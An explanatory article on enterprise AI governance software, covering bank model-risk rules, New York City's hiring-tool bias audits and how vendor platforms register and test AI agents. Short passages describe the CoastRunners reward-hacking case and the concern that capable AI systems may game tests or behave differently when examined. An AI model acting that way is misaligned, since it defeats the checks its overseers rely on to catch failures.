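# AI governance as an enterprise software market, and its distance from AI safety research

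## Two meanings of AI governance and where each came from

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Legislatures, regulators, standards bodies, auditors and insurers contribute to it, as do companies that write policies for their own staff. During the 2020s it also became something that organisations buy. Vendors sell software that lists a customer's AI systems, assesses the risks of each and stores evidence that the customer has followed the relevant rules. Consultancies sell advice, certification bodies sell certificates, and some insurers sell cover for AI failures.

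The term "AI governance" has two senses, and people who use it seldom say which one they mean. The policy sense concerns how a society, or the world as a whole, steers the technology. A policy researcher may spend the week on whether two rival states could verify an agreement to limit the training of very capable models. This sense grew out of research on what such models might do to war, political power and human survival. The corporate sense, enterprise AI governance, concerns how one organisation keeps track of its own AI use and keeps it within law and policy. A procurement officer with an AI governance budget is probably choosing a program that records which departments use which chatbots and who approved them. This sense grew out of bank supervision, compliance software, privacy law and the ethics codes of the late 2010s.

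### Research on the politics of advanced AI

The landmark text for the policy sense is Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. Dafoe, a political scientist, wrote that the field "studies how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems", where "advanced" meant substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than anything that existed in 2018. To motivate the work, he describes a leading laboratory that concludes one big push over 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research. The scenario raises the questions of what the laboratory and governments should do, and what arrangement could keep rivals from racing each other and cutting corners on safety.

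Dafoe sorted such questions into three clusters and compared them to the planning of a new city. Research on the technical landscape is like finding out the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics is like working out what developers, residents and businesses want and how they get in each other's way, and research on ideal governance is like drawing up the master plan. In Dafoe's scheme, AI safety covers the technical questions of how to build AI systems, while AI governance covers "the institutions and contexts in which AI is built and used".

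The agenda openly focuses on extreme risks, partly because, Dafoe writes, they are "often less likely to be addressed by the market". The reasoning rests on what economists call externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. If a company's AI system contributes to a war, or to a loss of human control over AI, most of the victims are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Many live in other countries, some are not yet born, and none can pay the company to be careful. So the policy sense of AI governance started from an expectation that private demand would not adequately address these risks. That expectation was untested, since in 2018 there was hardly a market to test it on.

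Dafoe (2022) later gave the term a descriptive and a normative layer in *AI Governance*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, repeating a distinction from the slides of a talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe 2019). The descriptive layer is the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, and the normative layer is the aspiration that these lead to good decisions. Dafoe includes norms and institutions from every part of society, so by this definition the policy sense of AI governance includes the corporate one, even a company's chatbot policy. In practice, the research focuses on other questions. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers proposals that range from new uses of existing legal authority to new institutions and temporary or permanent pauses.

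Still, the handbook chapter also gives a good reason not to treat the two senses as unrelated. In it, Dafoe recommends "scalable governance", meaning work on pressing problems that will also help with extreme ones later. On this view, a company that learns to keep track of its AI agents today might be building something that will be needed for a more dangerous generation of agents. Whether the products on sale do any of that depends on what they can detect.

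### Alignment research and severe risks

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. The usual example, which appears in Dafoe's 2018 agenda, is an AI system that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted it to race well, but they trained it on the game's score, and the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress towards the finish. The system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and learned to circle there, hitting them repeatedly while its boat caught fire and ran into other boats. It did not finish the race, but on average it scored about 20 per cent higher than human players.

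The software had not malfunctioned. It did very well on the quantity the researchers had chosen to measure, but that quantity was a poor stand-in for what they wanted. Dafoe describes failures like the boat's as a matter of being "too clever", and separates them from accidents that happen because an AI system is "too dumb", such as an image classifier that a small alteration can fool, or Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from Twitter users. More capable systems will make fewer "too dumb" mistakes, but they will also be better at finding solutions that nobody intended, so alignment researchers do not expect the problem to fade as AI improves. They also put much of their effort into detection, because a system that can find an unintended route to a high score may also find an unintended way to pass the test that its developers rely on to catch it.

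Severe risks are harms on the scale of mass casualties, major loss of human control over AI, or worse. The 2018 agenda lists four sources of catastrophe: totalitarian rule that surveillance and autonomous weapons make very hard to overturn, war between great powers, superhuman systems that do not fully share human values, and a slow erosion of values as competitors give up everything else to stay ahead. Only the third is a misalignment problem, so alignment research and work on severe risks overlap but are not the same. "Severe" refers to the scale of a harm, not to how much attention it deserves. A hiring algorithm that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants does real damage, but not enough to count as a severe risk. Enterprise AI governance mostly deals with damage of about that size.

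### The corporate definition

Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues at the University of Turku gave the corporate sense its best-known academic definition in *Defining organizational AI governance* (2022). They reviewed existing definitions and found that the society-level ones did not explain how an organisation should govern its own systems. They instead defined AI governance as "a system of rules, practices, processes, and technological tools" meant to ensure that an organisation's use of AI fits its strategies, objectives and values, meets legal requirements, and follows the ethical principles the organisation has adopted. They placed it within corporate governance and IT governance, and argued that it partly overlaps with data governance because AI systems both consume and produce data.

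The strategy, objectives and values in this definition are the organisation's own. The interests of outsiders count only through the law or through principles the organisation has adopted. A company could therefore satisfy the definition in full and still impose a large risk on the public, provided that neither the law nor its own principles forbade it. This is defensible, because Mäntymäki and colleagues wanted a definition that would also suit smaller organisations, which use AI but have no influence over how the technology develops. The definition seems about right for a firm that sorts invoices with a bought-in model, but it is much less suitable for a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

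The Turku group also complained that earlier definitions of AI governance had left out tools. Its own definition included software, and the analyst firm Gartner has since defined a market for that software. By the time the academic definition appeared, companies had been doing much of the work of AI governance for years under other names.

### What banks had to do about their models

The most developed of these older practices comes from banking. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the supervisory letter SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). It defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. Banks used such models to grant loans, value securities and plan their capital. Model risk is the harm that can follow when banks base decisions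 on models that are wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted the same guidance in 2017. Its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* explains that misuse can happen when a bank applies an existing model to a new product or market, or when customers change their behaviour and the model's simplifications stop holding.

The regulators' answer was "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective and informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer who reports to the model's developer has little incentive to find fault, one without the mathematics cannot, and one without standing in the bank will find faults that nobody fixes. The formal part of the challenge is validation, which under SR 11-7 has three elements:

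- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewers examine the design of the model and the evidence for the methods and variables in it.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** they check that it still performs as intended when products, clients or markets change.
- **Outcomes analysis:** they compare its outputs with what actually happened, for instance by back-testing it on a period that the developers did not use.

The letter said that people with no stake in the result should generally do this work, including for models that a bank buys from a vendor. It also called for a review of each model at least once a year, documentation that an outsider could follow, and an inventory of all models in use, under development or recently retired. It gave the board and senior management ultimate responsibility.

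Much of this carried over into the software market. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026), a paper on automated compliance checking, compares ten commercial AI governance products and finds that every one includes a registry of AI systems, which is the bank's model inventory under a new name. The vendor ModelOp explains SR 11-7 and effective challenge on its website, where it also offers demonstrations of its AI governance software.

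AI governance also took from the 2011 guidance the assumption that a model behaves the same whether or not someone is examining it. The guidance does address how people behave; the version that the FDIC adopted, for example, warns that a model's users rarely question results that favour them. But a credit-scoring formula does not behave differently when a validator examines it, so nobody in 2011 had reason to write a rule for a model that did. Alignment researchers do not make the same assumption about capable AI agents.

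On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three elements of validation but drops the annual review. It describes an inventory as "common industry practice", whereas under the 2011 guidance banks were supposed to have one. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance. However, a footnote in the Federal Reserve's document allows for action where poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

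The agencies also left generative AI and AI agents out of the new guidance because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers conventional machine-learning models. The rules from which enterprise AI governance took much of its method therefore do not cover chatbots or agents. The agencies say a bank's ordinary risk management should determine the controls for those systems.

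Part of the gap closed on 4 November 2026, when the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for bank examiners. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It sensibly suggests grading each use by the consequences of failure, the agency the bank hands over and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent with authority to start payments can therefore count as riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. However, the law firm Morrison Foerster tells clients in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. The OCC follows a recent executive order in using "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence,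 including fraud detection and customer service. In Dafoe's agenda, the term means AI that is vastly better than humans at all important tasks.

### Compliance software, privacy law and ethics codes

Banks had supervisors who asked about models, but most other companies came to AI governance through governance, risk and compliance (GRC), a more general function. GRC software spread in the 2000s, after the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of listed companies to report on their internal financial controls. Its basic unit is a record that links a rule to a risk, the risk to a control (a procedure meant to reduce it), and the control to a responsible person and some evidence that the procedure took place. One control can serve many rules, so a company that faces ten sets of requirements does not have to collect the same evidence ten times. This reuse of evidence is the main thing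 that AI governance platforms took from GRC. Like GRC software, they also depend on what people enter. A record that someone approved a system shows that the approval took place, but it is only indirect evidence about the system itself.

Vendors then learned from privacy law how quickly a regulation could create customers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the handling of personal data, has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people there, and it allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two of its duties were detailed enough to design a software product around. Article 30 requires organisations to record what personal data they process, why, and with whom they share it. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to put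 people's rights at high risk. A large company with hundreds of databases cannot easily do this in spreadsheets, and firms such as OneTrust, which started in 2016, sold questionnaires, registers and templates for the work.

Vendors can keep much of the product and replace "processing activity" with "AI system". Yang and colleagues compared ten AI governance products, including OneTrust, which they describe as scanning websites and applications for privacy and regulatory risks. The GDPR also gave vendors a sales argument they could reuse, that customers needed certain documents ready by a deadline or could be fined.

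The ethics codes supplied the vocabulary. Between about 2016 and 2020, companies, governments and professional bodies published many sets of AI principles. Google published its principles in June 2018, an expert group of the European Commission followed in April 2019, and the governments of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, did so in May 2019. The lists are similar, and in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) treat Australia's as close enough to the rest. Safety shares one of its eight principles with reliability, and the other seven are wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, contestability and accountability.

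Engineers could do little with such lists. Lu and colleagues observe that without practical guidance, practitioners have "nothing much beyond truisms", and the technical work that followed went largely into principles that lend themselves to mathematics, such as privacy and fairness. That helps explain why companies could buy tests for bias early on. Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues (2023), in *AI governance*, trace a growing demand for organisational AI governance directly to the surge of principles, and Lu and colleagues' catalogue already lists vendors of "responsible AI" tools among those involved in the field.

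Scholarship grew at the same time but settled little. *Responsible AI Governance* (Batool, Zowghi and Bano, 2024) reviewed 61 studies, four from 2018 and 27 from 2023. The studies most often presented governance solutions at the level of the organisation. Only five answered all of the reviewers' basic questions: who governs, what they govern, at which stage of development, and by what means. Companies that looked for a method in this literature would have found few complete ones, which left room for vendors and consultants to supply their own.

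### The rules and the evidence

Two documents, the EU AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework, come up constantly in the market. The EU AI Act is a binding regulation that entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices and places duties on those who provide or deploy "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores credit. It also places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". These extra duties are the closest the Act comes to addressing severe risks. The Act's duties take effect in stages, and those for high-risk systems did not yet apply in December 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups good practice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.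 Of the ten products compared by Yang and colleagues, six list the EU AI Act among the rules they support and five list a NIST framework.

Sellers of evidence use four terms that buyers easily confuse. An audit examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria. Assurance is the broader term for evidence from testing, audit or certification, offered to someone who has to rely on a system. Certification is an outside body's statement that something meets a standard. Management-system certification, the kind used with the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation's processes, not the safety of its product. Accreditation is formal approval of the bodies that issue certificates. A company can therefore hold a valid certificate from an accredited body even if nobody outside the company has ever tested its AI system.

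| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2011 | The Federal Reserve and the OCC issue SR 11-7 on model risk |
| June 2017 | The FDIC adopts the same guidance |
| May 2018 | The GDPR begins to apply |
| August 2018 | Dafoe publishes version 1.0 of the research agenda |
| May 2019 | OECD governments adopt principles for AI |
| February 2022 | Mäntymäki and colleagues define the corporate sense |
| January 2023 | NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework |
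| December 2023 | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish ISO/IEC 42001 |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| April 2026 | US bank regulators replace SR 11-7 and leave out generative AI and agents |
| November 2026 | The OCC issues a framework for examining banks' use of both |

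## New York's hiring law and the first required AI audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to make companies buy audits of commercial AI systems. Local Law 144, which the city enacted in December 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Before the law, companies could decide whether to commission an audit, what it should cover and how much to tell the public.

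HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' video interviews. After campaigners complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about its analysis of applicants' faces, the company voluntarily commissioned an audit in 2020 from O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, the firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021 HireVue presented the result as good news about the fairness of its assessments, and announced that it had stopped analysing faces. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected that the audit report did not support so broad a claim. The auditors had examined one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, but not the face analysis. HireVue was the client and wrote its own press release, so it could overstate the findings even if the auditors made no mistake.

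### What employers have to do

Local Law 144 took some of these choices away from the companies. It applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways a tool can qualify: the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. So an employer that picks interviewees by test score alone needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but gives the score 40 per cent of the weight and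 a recruiter's rating 60 per cent probably does not.

Employers must commission the audit, although most lease these tools from vendors. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that a city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere. The employer and its auditor therefore typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data and the tool's inner workings. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the companies that did. The company it audits can still pay it for the audit.

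The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants in New York City that it will use the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to grant the request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it. Penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The text does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. An employer that commits one violation every day for a year would owe at most $547,500.

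### The impact ratio

The audit consists mainly of one calculation, which the auditor repeats for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool advances 60 per cent of the men who apply and 45 per cent of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 0.75, and the ratio for men is 1. Some tools give scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This is a weaker test because it can miss a large disparity among the top tenth of applicants, who may be the only ones an employer interviews.

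US regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, the "four-fifths rule", for deciding when a gap in selection rates deserves investigation. They also ask whether chance could explain the gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard test, which divides the difference between two selection rates by its standard error and counts a result of at least 1.96 as significant. If 20 men and 20 women had applied in the example above, the tool would have advanced 12 men and 9 women. The test result would be 0.95, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 200 of each and the same selection rates, the result would be 3.0, which is significant.

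Local Law 144 sets no passing mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.30, has met the law's requirement, though it may still be breaking federal or state discrimination law. The city reasoned that applicants could avoid employers with bad figures, and that employers and vendors would improve their tools in anticipation.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool picks people who can do the job. Software that advanced applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large sample. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability either. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research on the public comments and attribute that omission partly to industry lobbying while the city was writing its rules.

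### What an average can hide

The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and from different kinds of job. Imagine a tool that screens 100 applicants from each of two groups for a warehouse job, and another 100 from each group for a finance job:

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (group B) |
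| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (group A) |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the pooled audit shows perfect equality.

A real hiring product can look acceptable overall and still fail for particular jobs. Bommasani and colleagues found this in data from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants by their performance in online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.62 per cent of the individual positions with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 that was also statistically significant. About 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants went to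 these positions. The figures do not come from audits under the New York law, and only about 40 per cent of the applicants had reported their race.

The case also shows how much an audit's findings depend on what the auditor gets to see. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Both results can be correct, because a model can meet such a constraint on its training data and still favour one group among later applicants.

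US employment law judges each job separately, so an employer can comply with Local Law 144 with a pooled audit and still face a discrimination claim over one position. Sarah Bana, who worked on the pymetrics research, says in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) that the legal exposure lies with the hiring firm, not the vendor.

Missing data causes a second problem. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. Suppose the auditor knows of 100 applicants from a group, of whom the tool advanced 50, and there are 25 more applicants whose group is unknown. If all 25 belonged to this group and the tool rejected them all, the group's selection rate would be 50 out of 125, or 40 per cent. If the tool advanced them all, the rate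 would be 75 out of 125, or 60 per cent. If the most selected group had a rate of 55 per cent, the auditor would report a ratio of 0.91, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1.09.

They applied this method to the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the method assigns every unknown applicant to whichever group is being examined. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

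### Who published an audit

Wright and colleagues ran the first large check of compliance. In the months after enforcement began, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13.

The students found no audit report for about 95 per cent of the employers they checked, but the study does not show how many of those employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have posted the report where the students did not find it. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases from a violation. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this gap in what the public can know.

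Some employers may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff or a federal investigator, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. If employers with poor results don't publish them, the published audits will make the tools in use look fairer than they are. This may be why 96 per cent of the ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8.

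Gerchick and colleagues later searched for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116 in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had one. In this larger set, 53 per cent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so the law did make some unfavourable results public. This finding is compatible with the earlier one, because an audit reports many ratios and counts if even one is below 0.8.

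Many of the reports were poor, however. For 62 per cent of the audits, the researchers could not tell which job the tool was for. Some reports used invented "test data" instead of data from real applicants, which the rules allow when there are too few real data, and at least one took its scores from a random-number function. Random scores would give every group about the same result, however the tool treated people. Several employers that used HireVue tools posted reports with many identical figures, probably because the auditor had pooled their data. Readers could not tell how much of each report was about the employer that posted it.

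People inside the industry had similar complaints. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed. Gerchick and colleagues recount that these auditors also worried that loose wording would let bad actors cherry-pick data or comply in a way that defeats the law's purpose. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, which matters because the market is so small. Of the 44 reports, Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20 per cent and BABL AI another 16 per cent.

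### How the city enforced the law

The DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received very few. Applicants rarely know how an employer weighs a score, so they can seldom tell whether the law protects them. In June 2025 the department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. She described the agency's approach as "education-first" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

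The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's enforcement on 2 December 2025. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, when the DCWP received two complaints about hiring tools, according to the news site Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public helpline, with their own complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of these calls never reached the DCWP. The operator advised one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

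The Comptroller's staff also repeated the DCWP's check of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, where the DCWP had found one problem. The violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. All 32 companies had already published an audit. Because the city keeps no register, the DCWP had taken their names from lists compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison is good evidence that the DCWP read audits carelessly, but it provides no information about employers that published none.

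The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and more use of the city's technical staff. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, and their article ends by inviting employers to discuss their audit needs with the firm.

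Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the DCWP rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the agency deserves more of the blame.

The agency's general direction changed in 2026. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the agency more money and staff. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and the council is also considering a bill to create an AI oversight office with its own complaint portal.

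The threat of enforcement can also increase demand for audits that companies keep private. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their existing bias audits under legal privilege, which helps keep the findings from opponents in a legal dispute.

### The auditors' case

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) give the fullest defence of this kind of work by people who do it. They all worked for BABL AI, and they acknowledge that the company would gain if audits became common. They propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets a public list of requirements derived from a law or standard. They model it on the financial audit, which lets investors rely on a company's accounts without redoing them.

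Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for the New York law. Eight concern the statistics, such as how the client defined a "selection" and which data it used. Three concern governance, including whether the client has made someone responsible for bias. A more detailed requirement is that this person have influence over changes to the product. The last three require a competent assessment of the risks. The governance and risk criteria go beyond what the law explicitly requires, because Lam and colleagues doubt that anyone can trust the ratios without knowing how the client arrived at them.

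The client tests the tool and submits its evidence. The auditor checks it, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation, and then publishes an opinion on each criterion. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the independence to judge their own work, though they concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. A favourable opinion assures an outsider that the client measured bias properly and has someone responsible for it. It does not mean the tool is fair, since none of the 14 criteria sets a minimum impact ratio.

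Lam and colleagues prefer narrow audits because they are easier to check. Two competent auditors can disagree indefinitely about whether a system is "responsible", but they should agree about whether the client disclosed a ratio for every disadvantaged group, and a reader can see when one of them got it wrong. Narrow audits are also cheap enough to repeat across a company with hundreds of algorithms.

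The research on Local Law 144 gives this argument some support. Gerchick and colleagues could find low ratios, random test data and missing applicants only because the law had made employers publish something. Almost nothing of the kind was public before 2023, and no law requires employers to publish comparable figures for human recruiters. A narrow audit is better than none if readers treat it as one measurement, but it can be worse if they take it as proof that a tool is unbiased, as some sellers encourage them to do. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor passed tools even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed one.

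Better criteria would help, but vague ones can take very little work to satisfy. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five audits of software that analyses DNA for criminal trials. All five could count as compliant with the relevant standard, but none set the limits on use that the standard's developers had wanted, partly because the standard required laboratories only to "address" or "consider" certain matters.

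The auditors' main worry is commercial pressure. Lam and colleagues warn of "opinion shopping", in which clients look for the auditor most likely to approve of them, and write that little or nothing stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but they work under independence rules that have developed over about two hundred years. An AI auditor that follows stricter rules than the law requires risks losing clients to more lenient competitors.

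## What an AI governance platform does, step by step

A New York bias audit covers a few statistics about one hiring tool, once a year. Vendors design AI governance platforms to cover every AI system a company uses, from first proposal to shutdown. What a platform can detect depends on its sources of information, and much of that information comes from the customer's own staff.

Navrina Singh and Eli Chen founded Credo AI, which makes one of the two main products, in 2020, according to AI Business' *Credo AI raises $5.5m to build ethical AI governance platform*. By 2024 the San Francisco company had raised $41.3 million. Its customers included Mastercard, Northrop Grumman and Booz Allen Hamilton, which was also an investor. In *Accelerating global growth and innovation in AI governance*, Credo AI dates the concept of AI governance to its own founding and claims to have "coined the term",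 but Dafoe had published a research agenda called *AI Governance* two years earlier. Credo AI has a better claim to being early in selling software made for AI governance. Its software first covered predictive models, such as those for credit scoring, then added controls for employees' chatbots. The company now markets it mainly as a way to govern agents.

IBM, which Gartner named a leader of the market in June 2026, built its platform from products it already had. It announced watsonx.governance in November 2023 and, as ITPro's *IBM’s watsonx.governance promises to build trust in generative AI* reported, released it that December. The platform combines Watson OpenScale, which monitors models, AI Factsheets, which records facts about them, and the model-risk features of OpenPages, IBM's GRC software. It clearly shows the influence of bank supervision. IBM's *Solution components in Governance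 console* lists a record type called "Challenge", and a model developer's standard permissions do not include editing reviews.

### From registration to approval

Suppose a European lender receives 1,000 personal loan applications a month and wants an AI agent to screen them. The agent reads each application, fetches the applicant's credit report and works out whether the applicant can afford the repayments. It then approves the application, rejects it or passes it to a loan officer. The agent runs on an outside developer's language model, which the lender pays to use over the internet.

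A product manager at the lender first registers the agent. In the basic form described in IBM's *Setting up an AI use case*, the manager must enter a name and choose an inventory, but the description, owner, risk level and supporting documents are optional. The fuller Governance console also has fields for the agent's purpose and the departments that must review it. In Credo AI's registry, an "agent card" lists the agent's purpose, tools, data sources and guardrails, and a graph shows the models and other agents it depends on. If the manager forgets to mention that the agent can approve loans without a loan officer, the record will be wrong, and the form cannot correct it.

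Staff use other agents without ever submitting the form. Vendors call AI systems that staff run without approval "shadow AI", and both companies sell ways to find them. Redmond Channel Partner's *IBM AI Agent Governance* (2025) describes how IBM's software connects to AllTrue.ai's, which helps customers find unsanctioned agents in cloud services and code repositories. IBM's platform can hold these agents in a "Discovered AI" library until someone registers them. This information comes from technical systems, so it does not depend on anyone's honesty or memory, but a search covers only the places that the customer has connected to it.

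Next, the lender has to classify the agent's risk. In IBM's basic form, someone picks the level by hand, and the documentation suggests "high" for a model that processes sensitive personal data. In the Governance console, staff complete a questionnaire that draws on IBM's own catalogue of AI risks. In *Securing AI Risk*, Sosa (2026) announced a standard assessment for new agents that covers training data, inputs and output behaviour. The lender did not train the model, so its staff can answer the questions about training data only from what the developer has disclosed. Credo AI also classifies the agent's autonomy. Its platform can pass policies between connected systems, so the loan agent can inherit any restrictions the lender has already put on the language model without the product manager having to look them up.

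The staff then work through a questionnaire for each law that might apply. IBM's form for the EU AI Act classifies a system as prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk. Software that scores people's credit is high-risk under the Act, so the loan agent should get that classification. But a manager who answers that the agent only prepares files for loan officers might get a lower one, even if the officers accept nearly everything the agent recommends.

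Credo AI's equivalent is the "policy pack". According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a pack turns a law, a standard or the customer's own policy into assessment requirements and report templates, and the customer's developers produce the evidence to fill them. Credo AI has packs for the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and has added AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. With a pack, the lender doesn't have to turn a long statute into a list of tasks itself, which is useful for a company without specialist lawyers.

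The software has little except descriptions of the agent until testing, when it receives data about what the agent does. IBM's *Managing data for model evaluations in watsonx.governance* distinguishes payload data, which are the system's inputs and outputs, from feedback data, which are cases with known correct answers. The customer has to upload the feedback data. Without feedback data, the platform can calculate whether the agent approves men more often than women, if the lender supplies the applicants' sex, but not whether the decisions were right.

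Correct answers are hard to get in lending. The lender can run the agent on old applications and compare its decisions with whether the borrowers repaid, but it has repayment records only for people it lent to. Nobody knows which rejected applicants would have repaid, so the lender learns little from the test about how well the agent judges people like them.

Agents also need tests of the steps they take, and Prasad lists several in *Effective governance frameworks for AI agents*, an article for IBM's developers. Suppose the lender wants the agent to check the applicant's identity, fetch the credit report, calculate affordability and then decide. An agent that calculates affordability before it has the credit report would pass a test that all four steps took place, but fail one that requires the exact order. Prasad also writes that good agents typically complete more than 75 per cent of their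 tasks, which for a decision-making agent means correct decisions. By that standard, the loan agent could get almost 250 applications a month wrong and still count as good. Livingston concedes in *Now GA*, an announcement of IBM's monitoring tools for agents, that stress testing before launch is "still manual and brittle".

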